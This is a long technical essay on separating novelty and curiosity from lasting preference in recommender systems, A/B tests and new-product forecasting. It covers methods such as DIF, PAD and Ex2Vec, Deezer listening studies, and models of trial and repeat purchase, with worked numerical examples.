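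DIF first uses pictures, sound and text to find established videos with content similar to the new video's (five for each new video in the offline tests). The recommender already has well-trained representations of these videos and of the user, so it can estimate how likely the user is to engage with each one. DIF averages these estimates, giving slightly more weight to closer matches, to get the pseudo-label *y*ᵖ, an estimate of how this user would respond to a video of this kind.

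The next step measures how far to distrust what the user did. Chen and colleagues use the relative entropy between the recorded label and the model's prediction, which for a click is again −ln ŷ, the ordinary training loss. They multiply it by an age factor, γ. Despite that role, γ depends on how many interactions the video has had and not on its release date. It is close to 1 for a video with few interactions and falls towards 0 as they accumulate. Writing *r* for the relative entropy and *y* for the recorded label, the blended label is

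$$t = r\gamma, \qquad w = \frac{t}{1+t}, \qquad y_{\text{blended}} = w\,y^{p} + (1-w)\,y$$

Suppose a user clicks on a new fado video, so the recorded label is 1. The model had predicted 0.5, the age factor is 0.9 and the pseudo-label is 0.3. The relative entropy is 0.693, which gives a *t* of 0.624 and a *w* of 0.384. The model therefore trains on a blended label of 0.384 × 0.3 + 0.616 × 1, or about 0.73, instead of 1.

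| Event | Prediction | Age factor | Pseudo-label | Blended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on a new video | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Click on an established video | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| More surprising click on a new video | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Skip of a new video | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the user skipped a video of a kind they usually like, and DIF gives the video partial credit on the assumption that haste or bad timing may explain the skip. Methods that only down-weight clicks cannot do this. In the third row, *t* would have been 1.45, but DIF keeps it below 1. The pseudo-label therefore never outweighs what the user did, and a click's label never falls below one half.

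Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough established videos, the pseudo-label comes close to the true probability that the user would interact with the new video. The proof assumes that the user responds similarly to similar content and that the estimates for established videos have no systematic error. The second assumption is doubtful if users are exploring. Even an established video with a million views is new to most people who come across it, so curiosity contributes to its clicks too. DIF can remove the effect of a misleading cover on one new video, but not the effect of a general curiosity about fado that raises clicks on every fado video.

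The method also handles new tastes poorly, as the loss-based methods do. A jazz listener's representation comes from jazz, so established fado videos will get low scores. If that listener is about to discover a love of fado, the low pseudo-label will lower the label on their first fado click. The effect is less harmful than truncation because the label stays above one half.

In offline tests on two Amazon datasets and one from TikTok, Chen and colleagues added DIF to three recommenders. For rarely chosen items, it gave higher recall than ordinary training and three competing methods in all nine combinations of dataset and recommender. With LightGCN on the TikTok data, recall among the top 20 rose from 0.0011 to 0.0052. Removing the age factor lowered it to 0.0010, and removing the weighting by similarity lowered it to 0.0031. These relative gains are large, but recall for rarely chosen items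 stayed below 0.01 on every dataset.

The live test ran for five days in January 2025. For new videos, total watch time rose by 2.9 percent, likes by 2.9 percent and long views by 2.7 percent, while short views fell by 2.0 percent. Fewer short views and more long ones are consistent with the system sending new videos to people who wanted them. But all of these are measures of engagement, and five days is too short to show whether viewers came to value the kinds of video the system offered them.

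### Trusting clicks on rarely seen items

Zeng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which clicks to doubt. Their method, popularity-aware denoising or PAD, starts with any weight *w* from a loss-based method and changes it to

$$w_{\text{PAD}} = (1-s) + s\,w$$

where *s* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the item's popularity. In their main setting, *s* is the square root of the item's popularity relative to the most popular item. The fado click with a predicted probability of 5 percent had a weight of 0.55 under plain reweighting. If the track is one percent as popular as the biggest hit, *s* is 0.1 and PAD raises the weight to 0.95. An equally surprising click on the hit itself would stay at 0.55.

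A theorem in the same work explains why rare items need this protection. If weights never rise as the loss rises, and losses tend to be larger for rare items than for popular ones, loss-based weighting always shifts the training signal towards popular items. For instance, if 80 clicks on popular items keep an average weight of 0.9 and 20 clicks on rare items keep 0.6, the ratio of popular to rare signal rises from 4 to 6. With *s* at 0.8 for the popular items and 0.1 for the rare ones, PAD would bring the ratio back to about 3.8. Zeng and colleagues present the theorem as conditional, and it does not apply if a model fits rare items as easily as popular ones.

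Their results depend on the model in a similar way. The figures are recall among the top 50.

| Model and data | No denoising | Best other denoising method | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF, Amazon books | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.137 |
| GMF, Yelp | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| NeuMF, Amazon books | 0.110 | 0.119 | 0.128 |
| NeuMF, Yelp | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.080 |
| LightGCN, Amazon books | 0.177 | 0.173 | 0.175 |
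| LightGCN, Yelp | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.114 |

PAD also did best with all three models on a small set of film ratings. With LightGCN on the two larger datasets, it beat the other denoising methods but not the model without denoising, perhaps because the graph already smooths out isolated errors. LightGCN without denoising also had the highest recall of all on those datasets, so a service that can run it may not need PAD. The test data contained only items that users had rated well, so it is better evidence of what they liked than held-out clicks would be.

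### Which clicks deserve more doubt?

DIF corrects a click on a new video more than a click on an established one, while PAD does the reverse. If a user clicks on a newly released fado video with few views, to which the model had given a probability of 0.5, DIF uses the earlier pseudo-label of 0.3 to lower the label from 1 to 0.73. It would lower the label only to 0.95 for a similar click on an established video. PAD leaves the label at 1 and gives the click a weight of 0.99 if the video is one percent as popular as the biggest hit. The same click on the hit would get a weight of 0.87.

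The difference comes from what each method assumes causes bad clicks. DIF assumes that unproven videos attract more of them, through their covers or a poor match with the audience, and that a person's response to similar established videos is a good guide to what they want. PAD assumes that bad clicks come mainly from heavy exposure. Under this assumption, people click on popular items because they see them so often, while someone who clicks on a rare item probably chose it deliberately.

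Both could be right about their own data. Kuaishou shows users newly released videos to test them, so someone who clicks on one may not have looked for it, whereas someone who reviews an obscure restaurant on Yelp has probably eaten there. The two methods also don't clearly distinguish new items from rare ones. DIF's age factor counts interactions, so it treats a 1970 fado recording with few plays the same as a clip uploaded this morning, although the evidence about clickbait concerns only new uploads.

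A survey like Meta's could settle the question, but clicks alone cannot, because each method rests on an assumption about which clicks reflect real interest. The service would ask a random sample of people who had just clicked how well the item matched their interests, then compare new or rare items with popular ones to which the model had given the same probability. If people reported a poor match more often for the new or rare items, the result would favour DIF, and if they did so less often, it would favour PAD. About 400 answers in each group would detect a difference of ten percentage points fairly reliably, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day.

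The sample would need to separate recent releases from old items with few plays, and people trying a kind of content for the first time from those who already know it. It would also help to show some items at random, so that rare ones also reach people the recommender would not have picked for them. An answer given right after a first play still reflects any pleasure that comes from novelty, so the service should ask some of the same people again once they know the item or others like it. If DIF's assumption held for videos uploaded that day and PAD's for the 1970 recording, the service could keep both methods and choose between them by release date.

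## How engagement changes after the first encounters

Few services could survey people again about every item, but a music service can observe the same listener playing the same track dozens of times. On their own, the information bonus and novelty pleasure of a new track would make interest highest at the first play and lower after that. Psychologists have also documented an opposing tendency, the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more because they have encountered it more often, even if they did not choose it or give it much attention. For example, a shopper can come to like a song after half hearing it several times in a supermarket.

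Liking does not keep growing, however. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne attributed changes in liking to habituation, which makes a strange thing more pleasant as people get used to it, and tedium, which sets in with repetition. If habituation dominates early and tedium later, liking follows an upside-down U. A first play of fado could then overstate the music's lasting value because the listener is curious, and understate it because the listener is not yet used to the music.

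Research on music only partly supports the upside-down U. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, cite a review in which 50 of 57 studies were compatible with it, but that count includes studies that found only one side of the curve. They also cite a meta-analysis that found the pattern across 268 curves from many kinds of experiment, but the opposite for sounds, a dip followed by a rise.

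### Forty exposures to a new track

Sguerra and colleagues, who work at the streaming service Deezer, looked for the pattern in its logs. For two months, they followed the 124 tracks on seven albums released on 19 November 2021. They kept the 125,000 listeners who had at least 40 exposures to one of the tracks. An exposure was any start of the track, even if the listener soon skipped it, and it counted as a listen if it lasted at least 30 seconds. They measured interest as the share of exposures that became listens.

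Interest in new albums rose over the first few exposures, peaked and then slowly fell. For 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, it only fell. This suggests that the early rise comes from getting to know the music, but publicity could also contribute, because new albums get far more of it in their first weeks than old ones do.

The peak came at about 12 exposures, according to a curve that the researchers fitted to the data:

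$$P(\text{listen at exposure } x) = \Phi(0.7952 + 0.0048x - 0.0002x^2)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a probability. The formula gives a 78.9 percent chance of a listen at the second exposure, 79.5 percent at the twelfth and 74.8 percent at the fortieth. The rise is about 0.6 percentage points, and the later fall is nearly eight times as large. A quadratic curve is symmetrical around its peak, but the real curve was not, so the actual rise may have been somewhat larger.

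The researchers left out the first exposure because a listener may play a new song once out of curiosity, and they considered the second exposure more representative of interest. This was sensible, but it means their curve cannot show how much curiosity adds to a first play. In a later set of Deezer logs, the median number of plays per listener-track pair was one, so a service that copied this rule and ignored every first play would lose all its positive evidence about at least half of those pairs.

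Forty exposures in two months is a lot, and Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that their listeners were mostly fans of the artists. Because the study required this many, every listener contributes to every point on the curve, so the fall cannot come from a change in who was still listening. But the requirement also excludes anyone who gave up on an album after three plays. The curve describes how interest develops in people who keep coming back, which a jazz listener trying fado may not do.

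The curve varied even among fans. Listeners aged 21 or under started with less interest than older ones, gained more over the first few exposures and then lost it faster. Four tracks from Adele's album *30* peaked after different numbers of exposures. A service that waited until the twelfth play to judge a track would judge too early for some listeners and tracks and too late for others.

### A model of interest that rises and falls

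A second Deezer study, *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), followed tracks released in August 2022 until the end of that year, counting a listen only if the person heard more than 80 percent of the track. It sorted pairs of listeners and tracks into four groups by total number of exposures, from 5–16 in the lowest group to 39–50 in the highest. In the lowest group, interest fell from the start. In the other three, it rose and then fell, with higher peaks in the groups with more exposures.

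Sorting pairs by their eventual number of exposures partly produces this result, since a track that someone starts to skip is unlikely to reach 39 exposures. The rise may therefore reflect the mere exposure effect, or only that people repeat the songs they turn out to like. A service offering an unfamiliar track cannot count on a rise, because it does not yet know which group the track will fall into.

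In all four groups, listeners finished about 62 percent of the tracks on first exposure. Whether someone finished a new song was therefore a very weak predictor of whether they would encounter it five times or fifty. The comparison excludes tracks with fewer than five exposures, so finishing might still help identify songs that people abandon right away.

Ex2Vec, the model that the researchers built on these findings, places every listener and every track in an abstract space. The distance between a listener and a track stands for how unfamiliar or difficult the track is to that person. Each play brings the two closer, and time without a play lets them drift apart again, as a memory fades. If *d*₀ is the starting distance and the past plays took place at times *t*ⱼ, the distance at time *t* is

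$$d(t) = \max\Big(d_0 - \lambda \sum_j (t - t_j + c)^{-0.5},\; 0\Big)$$

The number λ sets how strongly plays affect this listener, and *c* limits the effect of a play that has only just ended. Interest then depends on the distance through a curve with a peak in the middle:

$$\text{interest} = a\,d(t) - b\,d(t)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The listener finds a very close track boring and a very distant one too strange. In an invented example, *a* is 4, *b*, λ and *c* are all 1, time is measured in days, and the constant is zero, which makes the ideal distance 2. The listener starts at a distance of 2 from a new jazz track and 3.5 from a fado track, and plays each once a day for three days.

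| | Interest in the jazz track | Interest in the fado track |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first play | 4.00 | 1.75 |
| One day after the third play | 0.82 | 3.92 |
| 30 days later, with no more plays | 3.73 | 3.04 |

After three plays each, the jazz is less appealing and the fado more so, and a month without either restores the original order. In this model, interest doesn't settle at a single level once a track is familiar. To estimate a track's lasting value, a service would have to average the person's interest over time at the pace they would keep playing it. A listener who rations a song could value it more than one who plays it on a loop, even if both started at the same distance from it.

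The model has no separate term for curiosity. If someone plays a very strange track just to find out what it is like, the model can account for the play only by placing the track nearer the ideal distance or by rating the track or the listener more highly in general. Its estimate of the listener's taste would therefore include some inflation from novelty, which later plays or skips would have to correct.

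In a test with 3,600 listeners and 878 tracks, Ex2Vec predicted whether a listener would play a track to the end at each exposure, without training on that listener's history with the track. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on full listens and on skips, was 64.3 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and predicting that listeners would do what they did last time gave 59.9 percent. The gain over that rule supports the idea that interest changes with repetition, but by this measure the model was still wrong more than a third of the time.

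### Not every repeat counts the same

In Hu, Koren and Volinsky's recommendation method, confidence in a preference rises steadily with the number of interactions. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, argue that how much a repeat interaction counts as evidence should depend on how predictable people's behaviour is at that point.

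They grouped about 11 million Deezer interactions from 40,600 listeners by how many times the person had already played the track, and estimated the chance of a listen rather than a skip in each group. The chance peaked after about ten plays, close to the figure from the albums. The first interaction did not fit the rest of the curve, which they attribute to interest in hearing a song for the first time. People were also especially likely to listen again straight after a play and about 24 hours later.

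The next step combined the two factors in a grid, with one cell for each combination of play count and time-gap range. For each cell, the method starts from a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and updates it by adding the observed listens and skips to imaginary ones. With five imaginary listens and five imaginary skips, a cell with 90 observed listens and 30 observed skips gets an estimate of 95/130, or 73 percent, and a 95 percent interval about 15 points wide. A cell with three listens and one skip has the same observed share of listens but gets an estimate of 8/14, or 57 percent, with an interval about 49 points wide.

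One of the weights they tested sums these estimates over all of a listener's interactions with a track. Another first divides each estimate by the width of its interval plus a constant, so that well-measured patterns count for more. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, a company article on the same work, gives the example of a ninth play one day after the eighth, which is part of a strong and regular pattern. Forty plays separated by very long gaps are much less consistent.

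For a track played only once, there is no gap to measure, so the method uses its starting assumption of 50 percent. If nine later plays each had an estimate of 70 percent, the ten plays would have a total weight of 6.8, about 14 times the 0.5 for a single play. Plain counting gives a ratio of 10 to 1. The method therefore reduces the influence of a single play relative to repeated listening, but it gives all tracks played once the same weight, whether the play was a promising sign or just idle listening.

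The gains in recommendation were small. On the Deezer data, recall among the top ten recommendations was 2.39 percent with plain counting and 2.47 percent with the best new weight. On data from the music site Last.fm, the best new weight reached 3.51 percent, compared with 3.43 percent for the best older one. The items to predict were tracks that each listener had not played before but played during the test period. Repeat plays therefore help predict which new songs people will try, but the test did not measure whether people liked those songs. A test of lasting value would have needed to track later plays of the new songs.

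People also return repeatedly to whole genres, and this repetition is easy to misread. In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) grouped tracks that Deezer users tended to put in the same playlists, and followed what listeners played after entering a group that was new to them. As they went on, listeners moved from more popular tracks towards less popular ones that were more typical of the group. Someone's first fado track is therefore likely to be a crossover hit, and their response to it is a poor guide to how they would like the rest of the genre. If they play more fado later, they may have grown to like the sound or found singers who suit them better.

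### Novelty and primacy effects in whole products

Companies face a similar problem when they test a change to a product, usually by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with a control group that keeps the old version. In a novelty effect, the change raises engagement at first, but the increase shrinks as users get used to it. In a primacy effect, engagement grows as users learn to use the change. A company that stops the test early will overestimate the lasting benefit in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

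A novelty effect can occur without any pleasure in newness. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on the Microsoft News homepage that replaced a link to Outlook.com with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28 percent on the button, 27 percent on the button next to it and 4.7 percent on the whole page, but the difference from the control group shrank rapidly from day to day. Microsoft's explanation is that people clicked repeatedly because the button no longer did what they expected, and perhaps tried the one next to it to see whether that still worked. The company stopped the experiment early.

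A 2015 design reviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues measures such learning directly. A company divides users at random into many groups and introduces them to the change one group at a time. Each day, it compares the people who have had the change since the start with those who got it that day. Both see the same product on the same date and differ only in how long they have used it, so the difference between them measures the effect of experience.

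This requires many groups and advance planning. The estimator that Sadeghi and colleagues propose needs only the ordinary treatment and control groups. If *T* and *C* are the average engagement in each, the effect of learning by day *t* is

$$\hat\delta_t = (T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1)$$

In an invented example, treated users click 12 times on the first day and 10.5 times on the fourteenth, while control users click 10 times and then 10.2. Clicks fall by 1.5 in the treated group and rise by 0.2 in the control group, so the estimated effect of learning is −1.7. The initial gain of 2 clicks has shrunk to 0.3. The company can then fit the daily estimates with a curve that levels off, and estimate the long-term effect from the level the curve approaches.

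In a simulation in which the effect decayed at a rate of 0.333 a day, this estimator recovered a rate of 0.339. The older design, which had to split the same users into 14 groups, gave 0.581 with a standard error of more than 2. However, the older design compares groups on the same day, so it is largely unaffected if a change works better at weekends or before Christmas. The newer estimator will wrongly count that difference as learning.

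*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) combines the comparisons from all the groups that enter a test at different times. In simulations, this halved the width of the confidence intervals compared with the 2015 design. The paper also simulates a streaming service that puts an advertisement between streams. The advertisement drove people away, which lowered the total value of the users over time. Clicks per active user rose at first and then returned almost to normal, a pattern that would normally suggest no lasting harm. Averages among the users who remain can hide such a loss, just as the average rating of repeat orders leaves out the restaurants that people did not go back to.

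LinkedIn uses a simpler rule to flag novelty effects automatically. The system, described in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018), fits a curve to one week of daily effects, combining a term that decays slowly with one that decays fast. It flags a test if the curve fits well and moves in only one direction, and if the largest and smallest daily effects differ by more than chance would easily explain. Most of the teams it alerted had not expected a novelty effect. The system can wrongly flag a test that starts on a weekend, because a difference between weekends and weekdays can look like a decline.

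The rule can detect the effect but not measure its size, because each day's users include some who are seeing the change for the first time and others who have seen it often. A log that combines first and later plays of a fado track has the same problem. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring the size by giving the change to one group before another, as in the 2015 design.

They found novelty effects most often after big changes, with notifications, and with recommenders that choose from a small pool, such as LinkedIn's suggestions of people you may know. Once a LinkedIn member has connected with the best suggestions, the remaining ones are worse, so the decline in that case may have little to do with novelty in the psychological sense.

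### How often early results mislead

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) gives the fullest recent account of industry practice, based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants broadly agreed that the size of an effect often changes after the first few days, but that a gain rarely turns into a loss or the reverse. They disagreed about how much novelty effects matter for decisions. One platform discards the first few days of data, while some participants thought novelty would not usually change the decision.

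When Pinterest tested badges, the small markers that tell users there is something new to see, the number of people using the service each day initially rose by 7 percent. In the long run the gain was 2.5 percent. The badges did increase use, but the early figure overstated the lasting gain almost threefold.

Effects can also grow over time. On the internet radio service Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Experiments of that length are expensive, so companies try to forecast long-term effects instead. The method in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), for example, predicts a new experiment's long-term effect from its early data and many completed experiments.

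Early effects on engagement tend to reverse when a change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users, and the largest effects came from removing two terms aimed at clickbait and at sites built to carry advertising. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that after one month these users were more active than others by most measures, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active.

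YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's.

These cases may differ from Pinterest's because they involve mistaken expectations. When curiosity fades, a gain only shrinks towards the change's real value, but clickbait raises expectations that the content then disappoints. People who learn this may click less on everything the service offers, including posts they would have enjoyed, and total engagement can fall below where it started. This explanation fits the timing, but the published figures do not test it.

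Reversals may be rare, but Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. Microsoft's experimenters reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the other direction, and the workshop participants suspected that published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. But teams usually end tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so the experiments that run for months are not a representative sample of all changes.

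*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares predicted and measured engagement for 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The researchers used the first 14 days of each test to predict average daily engagement over 63 days. About 95 percent of the time, the predictions and the full 63 days of data led to the same conclusion about whether an effect was positive, negative or too small to distinguish from chance.

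That figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 79 percent of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so a rule that called every test inconclusive would have matched that same 79 percent. The first two weeks also make up 22 percent of the two-month average, which guarantees some agreement.

The two-week method identified only 65 percent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the two-month results. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched using the two-week method, 79 percent also passed at two months, and none were significantly harmful by the longer measurement. Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed launches are acceptable because shorter tests let the company try more ideas.

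### From a launch decision to one person's taste

An early engagement figure can be too inaccurate to measure taste and still lead to the right launch decision. Suppose a music service adds a row of unfamiliar genres to its home page, and weekly listening per person rises by 10 minutes at first, but the increase later settles at 4 minutes. The early figure is two and a half times the later one, but the service would launch the row on either figure. Sigerson and colleagues make the general point that agreement between decisions does not show that the underlying estimates are unbiased. A smaller error can change how a recommender ranks tracks, as it did when the information bonus put the fado above the jazz.

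The average also doesn't show who benefits. The lasting gain of 4 minutes could come from 60 percent of listeners gaining 10 minutes and 40 percent losing 5. Launching the row for everyone would still increase total listening, but it would be the wrong choice for the 40 percent who listen less.

Product tests have two further advantages over a recommender that has data on only one listener and one track. Random errors largely cancel out across hundreds of thousands of users, whereas a single listener may have played the track only twice. A test also has a control group that doesn't receive the change over the same weeks. The service cannot observe how often the same listener would have played the track had it already been familiar, so when plays fall off, it cannot easily determine whether the listener's curiosity has faded or they have had a busy month at work.

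Longer tests would not solve the problem either, because users get used to a product change, while a recommender can supply something new every day. A service might offer each listener a different unfamiliar track beside their usual jazz each day, with every track like the fado in the earlier example. The listener would pick the new track 73 percent of the time on the first day and still 73 percent of the time on the sixty-third, because that day's track is always new. The two-week and two-month results would agree, and the daily figures would show no novelty effect. Yet once a track became familiar, the listener would choose it over the jazz only 27 percent of the time.

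## How marketing and economics separate trial from taste

Grocery marketers faced this problem long before music services did. A new coffee can sell well for months because different households try it each week, even if few of them buy it again. The Fourt–Woodlock model of 1960 therefore forecasts first and repeat purchases separately and adds them up, according to the encyclopedia entry *Product forecasting*. It forecasts first purchases by multiplying the number of households by the share that try the product and the number of units they buy the first time. It forecasts repeat purchases by multiplying the number of triers by the share who buy again within the year, how often they do so, and how many units they buy each time.

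Parfitt and Collins (1967), in *Use of Consumer Panels or Brand-share Prediction*, used the same separation to predict a new brand's eventual market share. They developed the method from the records of a British panel of households, and a journal version followed in 1968. Their formula is

$$\text{long-run share} = \text{penetration} \times \text{repeat rate} \times \text{buying-rate index}$$

Penetration is the share of the category's buyers who ever try the brand. The repeat rate is the brand's share of those people's purchases in the category after they try it. The index compares how much they buy in the category with the average, so 1.2 means they buy 20 percent more than the average buyer.

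In an invented example, 1,000 households each buy one jar of coffee a month, so the index is 1. One new brand attracts 150, 120, 70, 40 and 20 first-time buyers in its first five months, and those buyers afterwards choose it for 10 percent of their coffee. A second brand attracts 30 first-time buyers in each of its first five months, but they afterwards choose it for 40 percent of their coffee.

| Jars sold | Widely tried brand | Often rebought brand |
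|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 150 | 30 |
| Month 3 | 97 | 54 |
| Each month from month 6 | 40 | 60 |
| First year | 794 | 690 |
| Second year | 480 | 720 |

The formula gives the first brand a long-run share of 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 percent, and the second 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 percent. A company that looked only at total sales would still prefer the wrong brand after a full year, and more data on first purchases would not help. *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series* reports that the number of people who try a brand in its first year is fairly easy to predict from the first thirteen weeks, using a multiplier from earlier launches. But that number does not show how many of them will buy it again.

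A music service could apply the same formula to fado, using the share of listeners who try it and the share of their later listening that goes to it. It would need to choose its unit of time carefully, since a shopper who has not bought coffee again after three weeks may still have half a jar left. In *Forecasting purchase rates of new products introduced in existing categories*, Dass, Moradi and Zihagh (2022) measured the wait for a repeat purchase by counting the household's purchases in the whole category rather than calendar time. This predicted both eventual trial and the first repeat more accurately in four cases. The equivalent for a listener would be the number of listening sessions since the first fado track.

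Later purchases may also be part of the trial. Fader, Hardie and Huang (2004), in *A Dynamic Changepoint Model for New Product Sales Forecasting*, examined a year-long market test of a new juice with 2,799 panellists. They fitted an established model to the first 26 weeks. The model assumed that each household bought at its own steady rate, and it adjusted for price and promotion. By week 52, its forecast of total sales was 23 percent too high, because early buyers were slowing down or dropping out.

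Their own model lets a household's buying rate change after any purchase. The probability of a change after purchase number *k* is

$$1 - a\,(1 - e^{-bk})$$

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, that probability is 61 percent after the first purchase and 8 percent after the fifth. A service that treated a second play of a fado track as evidence of settled taste would therefore remove only part of the inflation caused by novelty. Fader and colleagues also note that early triers tend to be heavy buyers of the whole category, so the first people to repeat are a poor guide to how later triers will behave.

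### A buyer who learns from use

Trial-and-repeat models count households' purchases but don't explain why a household tried the coffee. In *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Erdem and Keane (1996) built a model of the individual buyer that explains such choices. Buyers start with a belief about each brand's quality, and every use gives them a noisy signal of it, since a detergent may remove one stain and fail on the next. Advertisements also provide noisy signals.

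Leaving advertising aside, let the initial belief be normal with mean *m*₀ and standard deviation *s*₀, and let each experience *x* equal true quality plus noise with variance σ². After *n* experiences, Bayes' rule gives

$$m_n = \frac{m_0/s_0^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i/\sigma^2}{1/s_0^2 + n/\sigma^2}, \qquad s_n^2 = \frac{1}{1/s_0^2 + n/\sigma^2}$$

As in the earlier shrinkage formula, more precise evidence gets more weight. If the jazz listener expects 2.5 from a fado track, both standard deviations are 1 and the first play is worth 3.5, the listener's estimate rises to 3.0. The remaining uncertainty falls to 0.71, the same square-root decline as in the earlier fado table. Two people with the same expectations can form different opinions because one happened to hear the track on a bad day.

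A buyer who looks ahead also considers how today's choice will affect later ones. Writing *I* for what the buyer knows now, *I*′ for what they will know next time and *u* for the utility of using the product, the value of choosing option *j* is

$$V_j(I) = E[u_j \mid I] + \delta\, E\big[\max_k V_k(I') \mid I, j\big]$$

The discount factor δ (delta) is the weight on the next occasion relative to this one. If utility is simply the quality experienced, subtracting the value of the familiar option from that of the new one gives

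$$V_N - V_F = (m_N - m_F) + G$$

Here *G* is the discounted value of the better decisions the buyer expects to make later from having tried the new option. In *Learning Models*, a review of this literature, Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) call it the gain from trial. It is the information bonus, which appeared as κ*s* in the simpler index.

The fado example shows where the size of *G* comes from. As before, the jazz is worth 3 and the listener expects 2.5 from the fado, with a standard deviation of 1. Assume for now that one play would reveal the fado's true value and that δ is 1. There is a 31 percent chance that the fado will turn out better than the jazz; otherwise the listener will go back to the jazz. Averaged over both outcomes, knowing the fado's true value is worth about 0.20 on each later occasion. With two occasions to come, *G* is 0.40, less than the 0.50 that the listener expects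 to give up by playing the fado. With three, *G* is 0.59, so the fado is worth trying. With four or more, *G* stays at 0.70, because a listener who passes today can still try the track next time.

The bonus is also smaller when experience is noisy. If σ is 1 and the listener bases all later choices on a single play, the gain on each of those choices is about 0.10 instead of 0.20.

The buyers in Erdem and Keane's model also dislike risk, which counteracts the bonus. If the listener applies a penalty of 0.50 for uncertainty about the fado, the net effect of uncertainty is +0.09 with three later occasions and −0.30 with one. The same person can therefore have a positive κ at the start of a subscription and a negative one near the end. Ching and colleagues warn that researchers must assume a model to separate curiosity from caution in the net effect, because they cannot tell the two apart from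 raw choices alone.

A buyer may pay extra for an unfamiliar brand to learn whether they like it, so the price they are willing to pay overstates how much they value using it. Economists who calculate consumers' benefit from a demand curve would then overestimate that benefit in monetary terms, an error much like novelty inflation.

### Detergent, yogurt and ulcer drugs

Erdem and Keane estimated their model from 51 weeks of liquid detergent purchases by 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Seven brands were on sale, three of them launched between 1986 and 1988. Meters on the households' televisions recorded their exposure to advertisements.

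A standard model predicts a buyer's next purchase from a weighted average of past purchases, with more weight on recent ones. It scored 7,531 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. A learning model whose buyers considered only the current purchase scored 7,384, and one whose buyers looked ahead scored 7,378. Adding learning from use therefore improved the fit far more than adding buying in order to learn, although the second improvement was statistically significant.

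The difference between learning from experience and exploring on purpose matters for recommenders because people can learn without exploring. A listener who always plays whatever they expect to enjoy most will revise those expectations, but has no information bonus, meaning they place no extra value on a song for what playing it would teach them. Their first plays overstate lasting value only if they expected too much or enjoyed the novelty itself.

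Detergent may be a poor product for studying curiosity, because the estimates implied that buyers already had fairly precise beliefs about a new brand before using it and so had little to gain from a trial. Buyers were also averse to risk, and they learned far more from using a brand than from advertisements. In a simulation, raising a household's weekly chance of seeing an advertisement for the brand Surf from 23 to 70 percent had little effect on sales for about four months, but a substantial effect after seven or eight.

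Ackerberg (2003), in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets*, used advertising to find out how much people knew about a new yogurt before they first bought it. His model of their purchases assumes that buyers learn how well the yogurt suits them after buying it once. Advertising that informs people should therefore mainly affect those who have not tried the yogurt, whereas advertising that adds prestige should also affect experienced buyers. He found a strong informative effect and no significant prestige effect. This is good evidence that people were uncertain about the yogurt before trying it, but it does not show that they bought it to find out whether they liked it.

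Uncertainty was much greater in the market for ulcer drugs. Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, analysed a final sample of 98,634 prescriptions for 34,972 patients in Rome from 1990 to 1992. In their model, each patient has two unknown match values with each drug, one for symptom relief and one for the chance of recovery. They also sort patients into four types by the doctor's initial diagnosis, because doctors do not choose the first drug at random.

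Among patients who received eight prescriptions, 10 percent switched drugs at the second prescription, 8.8 percent at the third and 3.1 percent at the fourth. Crawford and Shum interpreted the early switching as a sign of experimentation. Switching rose again later, possibly because some patients had learned that their drug suited them badly. But Crawford and Shum's estimates also showed strong risk aversion. For the most common type of patient, one prescription of ranitidine, the market leader, reduced the variance of the belief about symptom relief from 2.48 to 0.70, which made every other drug look risky by comparison.

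In a simulation where patients knew from the start how well each drug suited them, ranitidine's share of prescriptions fell from 60 to 22 percent, and the average number of different drugs per patient rose from 1.4 to 1.9. Many patients in the model had stayed with ranitidine because it was the drug they knew, even though another would have suited them better. If that is right, repeat choices can overstate the lasting value of a familiar option relative to untried ones, and a service that gives less weight to first plays and more to repeats would make this error worse.

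The exact size of that fall depends on the model's estimate of how much match values vary between patients, and on its assumption that doctors choose purely in their patients' interests. Experimentation also helped patients in the simulations. Their average utility was −28.7 under existing conditions, −26.4 with full knowledge, and below −30 if they had to stay with their first drug.

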